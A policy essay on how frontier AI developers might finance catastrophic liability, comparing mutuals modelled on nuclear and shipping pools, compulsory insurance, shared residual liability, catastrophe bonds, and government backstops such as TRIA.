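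The reinsurers have also limited their cover for malicious cyberattacks. They normally pay any number of large claims in a year, but for these attacks they will pay at most $1.6bn a year on the parts of claims above $750m, and the clubs share any shortfall. One cyberattack could disable many ships at once, and an AI catastrophe could similarly cause many losses together. The members of a mutual may have to cover the losses that outside reinsurers refuse.

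### The companies that founded ACE and XL

In the mid-1980s, American liability insurers raised prices steeply and cut their limits, and many large companies could not replace the upper layers of their towers. The broker Marsh helped them start their own insurers. In 1985, 34 companies funded ACE, and in 1986, 68 companies funded XL. Both operated from Bermuda and specialised in very large liability claims. They introduced a new policy form that let a policyholder combine many injuries with one cause into a single occurrence.

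Neither ACE nor XL stayed under its customers' control. XL sold shares to the public in 1991 and ACE in 1993. ACE bought Chubb in 2016 and took its name. XL now belongs to the French insurer AXA and leads the shipping clubs' reinsurance. The founders had solved a temporary shortage, and once they could buy cover elsewhere they had less reason to own an insurer. AEGIS, a mutual for utilities, has kept its original purpose. It collected $1.7bn in premiums from its members in 2025, and another $1.3bn through a London business that spreads its risks more widely.

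ACE and XL are the most natural model for developers that cannot fill a tower, but their founders came from many industries, so a disaster at a chemical company did not make a claim from a bank much more likely. Five developers would be insuring one another against much the same failure. They could bring in more capital by inviting large deployers to join. But a faulty model could harm the deployers too, and they might then sue the developer with whom they share a board.

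### What five developers could promise

Suppose five developers each promise to pay $1bn after a catastrophe at any one of them.

| Situation | Money that victims could collect |
|---|---|
| On paper | $5bn |
| The developer at fault goes bankrupt | $4bn |
| Two others also lose so much business that they cannot pay | $2bn |
| All five paid $1bn into a fund beforehand | $5bn, if the fund kept its value |

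The promise to pay after an accident loses about 1% of its value when one of 95 reactors fails, or more if the owner has several reactors, but it would lose 20% if one of five developers failed. An AI disaster could also frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry just when the surviving developers had to pay. A fund paid in advance would solve this problem, provided it did not invest in AI companies, but each developer would have to lock up $1bn. If the four survivors instead paid after the disaster, in instalments as slow as those for reactors, the first year would bring in only about $625m of the $4bn they owed.

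Promises to pay one another's losses can still be much cheaper than insurance. The example developer would pay $49.6m a year for its top layer, of which only $1.6m is expected loss. Suppose five identical developers stopped buying this layer and agreed to cover one another's losses in it. If one suffered a loss that used up the whole $600m, the other four would pay $150m each. Keeping $150m ready would cost each developer $12m a year at the example's 8%. Adding the $1.6m of expected loss brings each developer's annual cost to about $14m, instead of $49.6m.

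The saving depends on the disasters happening separately. If one flaw caused all five developers to lose the full $600m, each would owe the others as much as they owed it, so each would end up paying for its own disaster. Insurers would at least bring in money from outside the group.

That is a reason to combine insurers with a developers' mutual. Nuclear power and shipping both combine insurance with pooling by the industry, but in opposite orders. In nuclear power, insurers pay first and the industry pays for the largest losses, because insurers would risk only a limited sum. In shipping, the shipowners' mutual clubs pay first and pass the largest losses to reinsurers, so members deal with the claims they understand best. The shipping order would suit AI better, since developers' own money is least dependable after the worst disasters. But insurers are reluctant to cover those disasters,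 so developers may have to cover the largest losses themselves, as the nuclear industry does.

Two further differences weaken the nuclear precedent. Reactors are comparable and slow to change, so their owners can reasonably make the same promise, whereas AI developers differ enormously in wealth and keep replacing their models. Most utilities also served their own regions and had little to gain from another utility's troubles, while a developer may pick up customers when a rival gets into trouble.

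### Trout's case for a mandate

Developers are unlikely to form a mutual while the richest can do without insurance. Trout therefore wants the law to require cover, but warns that a carelessly written requirement would achieve little.

| | Mandate that Trout rejects | Mandate that Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
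| Harms covered | A wide range, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophes that insurers cannot exclude |
| Limit | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including a captive | Financially strong ones, excluding captives |

Under the first mandate, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for the business, make only a modest effort to understand the risk and learn more as claims come in. The largest developers would use their captive insurers. The second mandate would concentrate a large risk in a few policies, so an insurer would need to understand the risk before any claims came in. The named catastrophes might include attacks with biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and disasters involving large numbers of AI agents.

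The ban on captives is the most debatable part. A captive that actually held $2bn could pay victims as reliably as a mutual. Trout objects on safety grounds, because a captive answers to its parent and would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence or its haste to beat rivals. A poor credit rating also does little harm to a captive, which has no other customers to lose. And if the richest developers insured themselves, too few would be left to support a market for the rest. These are good reasons to stop a captive from covering the whole $2bn, but weaker reasons to stop it from covering the first $100m, which the example developer would pay itself anyway.

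Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell cover on this scale, and Trout would not count it a success if AI development halted because developers could not buy a policy. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they do not. Such an association is a pool that insurers join under pressure from the state. Trout expects it to charge much more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to members, and to do somewhat less to prevent accidents. However, its capital would come from outside the AI industry, an advantage that Trout does not stress.

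NEIL's rules give a rough idea of what a mutual might charge. Suppose a mutual with five members has to be able to raise $2bn from the four that survive, and can call on each for ten times its annual premium. Each member must then pay $50m a year, or 2.5% of the limit, well below the 6% to 10% that insurers had in mind for much smaller amounts. After eight years without a loss, the five members would have paid in $2bn, before expenses and investment income. Until then, each would need to be able to find another $500m at short notice. If keeping that money available cost 8% a year, each member's total annual cost would be $90m, or 4.5% of the limit. The extra cost would be much lower for a developer that already holds tens of billions in cash.

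Trout also considers whether compulsory insurance would create a powerful lobby against new liabilities. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them, and courts tend to award more against insured defendants. This is only partly reassuring about a developers' mutual, because its owners would be some of the richest companies in the world, and the mutual would give them a permanent organisation for agreeing on what they wanted from legislators.

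### Making every developer liable for the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a legal duty instead of an insurance policy. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on American guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt insurer.

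Suppose a disaster costs the example developer $7.1bn. It pays its $100m retention, its insurers pay $1bn, and it pays another $2bn before going bankrupt. Its four rivals owe the remaining $4bn. Friedman would divide that $4bn according to each rival's riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If the four rivals had risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $1.6bn, $1.2bn, $0.8bn and $0.4bn.

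Friedman hopes that developers would reduce their riskiness to lower their share. But all three suggested measures are measures of size, so a large developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before, and would owe less only if it shrank. The formula would also need a measure of safety, which the developers would certainly fight over.

Sharing the bill should also give developers a reason to watch one another, negotiate safety agreements and give away tools for controlling their models. But the incentive to cooperate may be quite weak. If each of four rivals had a 0.1% chance a year of leaving a developer with a $1bn bill, the expected cost would be $4m a year, which would hardly influence a company that spends tens of billions on computing. The prospect of a very large disaster would be a stronger incentive, but the promise to share the bill would also be less believable.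 Friedman cites an estimate of $125bn for the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Four rivals splitting a bill of that size equally would each owe more than $31bn, and if one failed, the others would presumably have to cover its share.

Friedman also acknowledges that if courts rarely hold developers liable, rivals will have nothing to fear from the proposed duty. The duty would sit above other arrangements, such as a developer's own insurance, which would raise the point at which its rivals had to pay. The rivals could also form a mutual to insure themselves against the duty, as large American law firms have done for malpractice claims despite competing for clients.

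### Whether shared losses make developers careless

Sharing losses also brings moral hazard. Suppose a mutual of five equal members pays $1bn for a catastrophe at any of them, and a safety measure costing $2m a year would cut one member's yearly risk from 2% to 1.5%. The measure would save the mutual $5m a year on average, but the member bears only a fifth of the mutual's losses, so it would save only $1m. If the member considered only the mutual's payments, it would not buy the measure.

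The other four would save $1m each, so they have a reason to make the measure a condition of membership. If all five adopted it, each would pay $2m and save $5m. Friedman similarly argues that the danger of carelessness can be useful, because it makes rivals more eager to monitor one another. That is plausible for measures that cost only money. If a measure also delayed a new model by a month, each developer might want the rule to apply only to the others. A binding rule would solve that problem among the members, but it would not apply to a competitor in a country without the mandate.

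Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay nothing until the developer at fault had used up everything it had. This protects the incentive to take care, but the developer must be ruined before victims receive the rest of their money. Its bankruptcy might also interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its models. Friedman therefore considers making rivals pay damages above a fixed sum, and treating their money as a loan that the developer must repay. The loan is probably the better compromise, because the developer would survive but still bear the cost.

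### Rivals as inspectors

Members of a mutual know what to look for and can recognise a weak excuse. But they are also competitors, so a developer would be especially reluctant to show them an unreleased model. If developers lent engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do, an engineer could return to a rival after six months with knowledge of that model.

The shipping clubs offer a partial answer. Shipowners sit on each club's board, but professional managers run the club. A developers' mutual could likewise employ its own inspectors, bar them from working for a member for some years after they leave, and give the board only a summary of each inspection. It would have to pay the inspectors very well, since they could earn a great deal at a developer. The board would also have to trust findings that it could not check in detail.

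The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was able to remove a chief executive partly because a regulator backed it. A mutual's inspectors would similarly need to be able to take problems to the government. Otherwise, members could respond to a serious warning by quietly agreeing to ignore one another's faults. They would be most tempted to do so if several had the same fault and none wanted to pay to fix it.

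### Unfair prices and newcomers

Each member would want the mutual to charge the others more. A price based on usage would cost the most popular developer the most, and that developer would argue that its models were safer. A price based on safety tests would favour whoever had the most influence over the choice of tests. If the safest member felt overcharged, it might leave. If the law required developers to carry insurance and barred captives, leaving would be difficult, but the majority of members would also have power over a rival that could not legally operate without cover.

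Calls would probably be hardest on newcomers. A start-up without a good credit rating might have to find collateral for a $500m call before it had earned anything. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. Thresholds can be awkward, however, as Price-Anderson shows. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one large reactor and would owe up to $165.9m after someone else's accident, while a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, because each is below the 100-megawatt threshold. Developers could similarly design a model to fall just below a limit on computing power.

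The shipping clubs' rules for outside insurers would be worth copying. An outside insurer that wants to share in the pool must be financially sound, offer similar cover and contribute fairly to claims. If the clubs refuse, they must give written reasons within ten days, and the insurer can appeal to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. A new developer should have the same rights against a mutual owned by its competitors, and should get temporary cover while it waits for a decision.

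### What competition law would allow

Competitors who form a mutual have to agree on prices, and regulators may object to rules like those of the shipping clubs, which limited price competition. When a shipowner wanted to change clubs, the new club could not quote less than the old one unless an expert committee found the old rate unreasonably high. From 1985 a club could undercut another if it signed up the shipowner by the end of September, but only one such attempt succeeded, and clubs later stopped using the procedure.

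In 1997 the European Commission objected that the rules prevented competition on price and that the clubs' common minimum level of cover, then about $18bn, was more than many shipowners wanted to buy. The clubs cut the minimum to about $4.25bn and began to compete on administrative costs. The Commission then exempted the agreements for ten years. It accepted that clubs could offer such high cover only by sharing claims, and that sharing could not work without some limits on undercutting, as Mondaq explains. Otherwise, a club could win business by charging too little, and the other clubs would have to help pay the resulting claims.

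The exemption expired in 2009. The European Commission opened a second investigation in 2010 and closed it two years later because the evidence was not conclusive enough to confirm its concerns, according to its *Antitrust* (2012). The clubs kept their pool after years of argument and several concessions.

Developers could use the same defence for sharing claims and setting premiums. Safety rules would be harder to defend, because a mutual that could make a member delay a model would be restricting competition in AI itself. Friedman thinks that American courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but recommends that Congress write an explicit exemption into the law. The exemption should be narrow, so that the mutual could, for example, require a test before a release, but members could not discuss launch dates or what they charged customers. A ten-year exemption would be too long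 in an industry that changes so quickly. One that expired after three years would let the authorities check whether the mutual had made its members' models safer or only kept new rivals out.

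## Paying for losses above private cover

The example developer's insurers stop paying once a loss passes $1.1bn. Trout and colleagues describe an AI disaster with about $100bn in direct damage, a hundred times what the tower can pay. Some people in the industry think their report's warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). But even a disaster a tenth as large would cost ten times the tower's limit.

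The insurance industry as a whole could pay more, though not easily. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury set American insurers' combined retention for 2026 at $58.7bn, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026*. That retention is based on 20% of their premiums for the relevant kinds of commercial insurance, which implies premiums of roughly $290bn a year. A $100bn disaster would take about a third of those premiums, most of which insurers need for ordinary claims and expenses. Insurers also have capital, but some of it is in shares, and AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. An AI disaster could therefore reduce the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived.

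Suppose the $100bn disaster happens, and the example developer can find $2bn beyond its retention before it goes bankrupt. Together with the retention and the tower's $1bn, that gives victims $3.1bn, or about three cents for each dollar of damage. Unless the government steps in, they bear whatever their own insurance doesn't cover. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise in advance to let a critical industry collapse or leave disaster victims without relief. Taxpayers are therefore already insuring frontier developers to some extent, without charging them or setting any conditions.

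Much of the economic harm from an AI disaster might fall outside any liability claim. A restaurant that lost customers in a resulting recession, for example, could hardly sue the developer. According to estimates cited by Trout and colleagues, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150bn in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up only $56bn. Consumers' fear caused most of the rest, and the sudden loss of insurance made the damage worse. A $100bn AI disaster could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI.

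### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors to pay for a disaster. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them too.

Suppose the example developer wants another $500m of cover above $1.1bn for three years. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond. Investors pay that company $500m, which it keeps in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. The bond's terms define a trigger, the event that releases the collateral to pay for the disaster. If the trigger is the developer's liability for a single event, the bond works as follows.

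| Developer's liability | Bond pays | Investors get back at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1.1bn | Nothing | $500m |
| $1.3bn | $200m | $300m |
| $1.6bn or more | $500m | Nothing |

The main attraction of collateral is that the money is set aside before the disaster. It would be unaffected if an insurer on the tower went bankrupt or a rival developer broke its promise to contribute.

A trigger could measure several things, and AI Frontiers expects early bonds to experiment.

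| What the trigger measures | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages that a court awards | Matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A technical event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Pays quickly | The event may occur without a catastrophe, or the reverse |
| Total losses from AI across the industry | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | One developer's carelessness can use up cover for the rest |

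A bond could also combine the two triggers. A technical event would move the collateral into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it to pay claims. Investors would then not lose their money to a false alarm. But if a lawsuit lasted five years, locking up $500m would cost them $200m in lost returns at the 8% a year used to price the example tower, so they would want a higher coupon.

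AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. Buyers of catastrophe bonds have usually wanted an extra return of two to five times the expected loss, and the proposal allows four to six times for such an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%, or $50m to $70m a year on the example bond. Five developers each paying $10m a year could together support $350m to $500m of cover, at most half of the example tower. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, but $5bn would pay for only a twentieth of a $100bn disaster.

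The public could also learn something about the danger from the price. AI Frontiers argues that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger. Even a bond that sold would give only a rough estimate of the risk. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% if investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, and 1.7% if they want six times. A sudden rise in one developer's coupon would be more informative, particularly if its rivals' coupons stayed the same.

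Full collateral makes these bonds expensive. At 8%, $500m of collateral costs $40m a year, while an insurer that could safely hold 20 cents for each dollar of cover would need only $8m. This is one reason catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, as Trout and colleagues report. A disaster that triggered an AI bond would probably also push down technology shares, adding to investors' risk. Investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but the bet would lose money whenever AI companies did well.

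Investors would also know much less than the developer, which would be most eager to issue a bond when it had found something alarming in its newest model. AI Frontiers proposes that independent assessors score each developer's safety and that riskier developers pay a surcharge on the coupon. Developers would also have to accept audits and publish the results. This could work, but it requires the same testing that insurers find hard to arrange, and Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace that testing.

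So far, insurers have considered selling investors bonds of up to $1bn to cover data centres, mainly against natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes, according to Singh in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*.

### How terrorism insurance came back

A government can borrow $100bn after a disaster without having collected the money beforehand. Since 2002, the United States has promised to do something similar for terrorism losses.

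Insurers and reinsurers abandoned terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Lenders would not finance large buildings without it, so construction projects stopped. Congress responded in late 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, or TRIA (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026).

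TRIA requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until the total for all insurers reaches $100bn in a year. Suppose an insurer with $1bn of these premiums owes $700m in claims. It pays the first $200m and a fifth of the other $500m, so it bears $300m and the government bears $400m.

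If the industry's losses stay below the $58.7bn combined retention, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial policies (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). After a larger attack, taxpayers might never get all their money back.

The programme restored the market. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that it had made private terrorism insurance more robust. But it has never had a claim, according to the sponsor of a bill to extend it, quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. So nobody knows how well it would work after an attack. The programme expires at the end of 2027. Both houses of Congress have voted to extend it for seven years, but in late September 2026 they still had to agree on some of its thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension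 as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise, so Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy. They cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has created moral hazard. The problem could be worse with AI, because a developer decides how carefully to test its models, whereas an insurer or a landlord has little influence over whether terrorists attack.

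Suppose the government promised, free of charge, to pay the example developer's losses between $1.1bn and $20bn. Without that promise, the testing programme that costs $1m a year and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter would save the insured developer $1.95m a year. But $1.45m of that saving comes from losses above the tower, which the government would now bear. The developer would save only $0.5m a year, less than the tests cost, and would no longer want to pay for them.

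The programme's yearly exercise, in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, would be worth copying even without a subsidy. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a cloud provider with malware. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses above $240bn. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI, and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4m to $7m a year to run. The exercise would show how large a backstop might need to be, though not how likely the government would be to pay. It might also underestimate the losses from an AI disaster that set off others.

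### Charging for the government's promise

Britain charges insurers in advance for its terrorism backstop. Insurers founded Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign drove reinsurers out of the market. They pay premiums into its fund, and Pool Re pays the government for a guarantee in case the fund runs out. CSIS reports that Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism in 2018.

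For AI, as with a developers' mutual, collecting money in advance would be safer than imposing surcharges after a disaster, though a flat charge would not reward safer developers. A government that commits in advance to paying for losses can ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements and disclosure. They add that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private tester could produce.

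Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government scheme that would charge developers a risk-based fee. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay the fee for each training run. The government would pay for the disasters the scheme covered. It would deal with developers directly rather than through insurers, so that the fee could influence their decisions.

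To set the fee, a government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate its probability in a regular survey. The simplest formula multiplies the two, so a 0.1% chance of a $500bn disaster would mean a fee of $500m. If the experts thought the chance was 0.01%, the fee would be $50m.

The survey would include the developers, who know most about their models but want a low fee. Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so answers that prove more common than predicted score highest. For example, if the experts predict that 25% will say a disaster has more than a 0.1% chance of happening, but 40% say so, that answer gets a positive score.

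| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | ln(40/25) = 0.47 |
| No | 75% | 60% | ln(60/75) = −0.22 |

Experts who said yes would therefore earn more. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who believes the danger is high will usually expect that belief to be more common than the average prediction suggests. An honest answer is then the best way to earn a high score, provided that most of the other experts are honest too.

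A developer might still save more from a lower fee than it could earn by answering honestly. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine anyone who colluded. Finding enough experts who do not work for developers could be difficult.

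More fundamentally, the method rewards surprisingly popular answers, whether or not they are correct. If nearly all the experts shared a mistake, they could answer honestly and still set the wrong fee, and decades might pass before a disaster revealed the error.

The fee might also fail to reward safety. Trout criticises the old indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the reactor more carefully. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, careful and careless developers would pay the same for training runs of the same size.

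Some of the fees would go to safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money under a rule called Quadratic Financing. The rule takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the result to give the project's total budget. If five developers gave $1m each, the project would receive $25m, including $20m from the government, whereas a project given $5m by one developer would receive no government money.

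The rule directs public money to research that many developers want but that each would prefer the others to fund. It also gives developers a reason to cheat, because one that disguised its $5m as five separate gifts of $1m would get an extra $20m for its favourite project. Trout accepts that the government would have to guard against fraud and collusion, and that both the survey method and the matching rule need more testing.

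### Backstops and shields in 2026

Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop for AI liability, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 (Hindustan Times). CSIS wants Congress to prepare one in stages and to place it above the industry's own money, as in nuclear power. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Without clear definitions, insurers and policyholders can argue for years over whether a loss is covered. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4bn of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they did not settle until January 2024.

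The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS is too optimistic when it replies that, if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. A free government guarantee can encourage developers to take more risk even if it never pays out.

Extending the terrorism programme would not be enough. The Washington research institute FDD (2026) argues for a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyberattacks because most attacks on companies probably do not count as terrorism. An accident in which an AI agent shut down a payment network would not count either.

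A backstop helps victims when a developer cannot pay, whereas a liability shield prevents them from claiming against the developer. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some claims over "critical harms", including at least $1bn of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). Under such a law, the victims of an accident that destroyed $900m of property could claim on the example tower, but if the damage reached $1.1bn, the developer and its insurers might owe them nothing.

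Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability", because liability makes them careful. He said the companies were asking for an exemption. But the waiver in Anthropic's plan for a slowdown, published days earlier, covered only conversations about safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. It would not have stopped victims from suing.

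The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. According to Mondaq in October, none of the competing proposals in Congress was likely to advance soon.

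Someone who opposes a liability shield can still support a government backstop. Congress could keep the developer liable for everything it was able to pay and have the government cover only the rest. That would preserve most of the incentive Bessent wants, especially for the richest developers, which have the most to lose. A small developer would still have little reason to worry about damage far beyond its means, so it would also need to pay a fee in advance.

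### Losses that money cannot repair

Even a government would struggle to compensate people for the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid caused more than $10tn of direct, health-related losses in the United States, which is about $30,000 per American. To repay all of that, the government would have to tax or borrow from largely the same people it was compensating. This could spread the loss more fairly, but it could not bring back the dead. Compensation would be impossible if an AI disaster killed everyone.

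The law could instead make developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running an uninsurable risk. Suppose an accident did $10m of harm but had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1tn. The court could add $100m in punitive damages, which is the $1tn loss multiplied by its probability.

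Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that juries would have to guess at the probabilities, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. There might also be no smaller accident to serve as a warning. Trout's fee doesn't depend on such an accident, because developers would pay it before training a model, but the probabilities it relies on are just as uncertain.

Neither payment would stop a rich developer willing to take the risk. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that catastrophic harm calls for licensing, independent tests before release and the legal power to halt dangerous work. Preventing a disaster that might leave no survivors would require that power to cover training too, because a model could cause harm before release.
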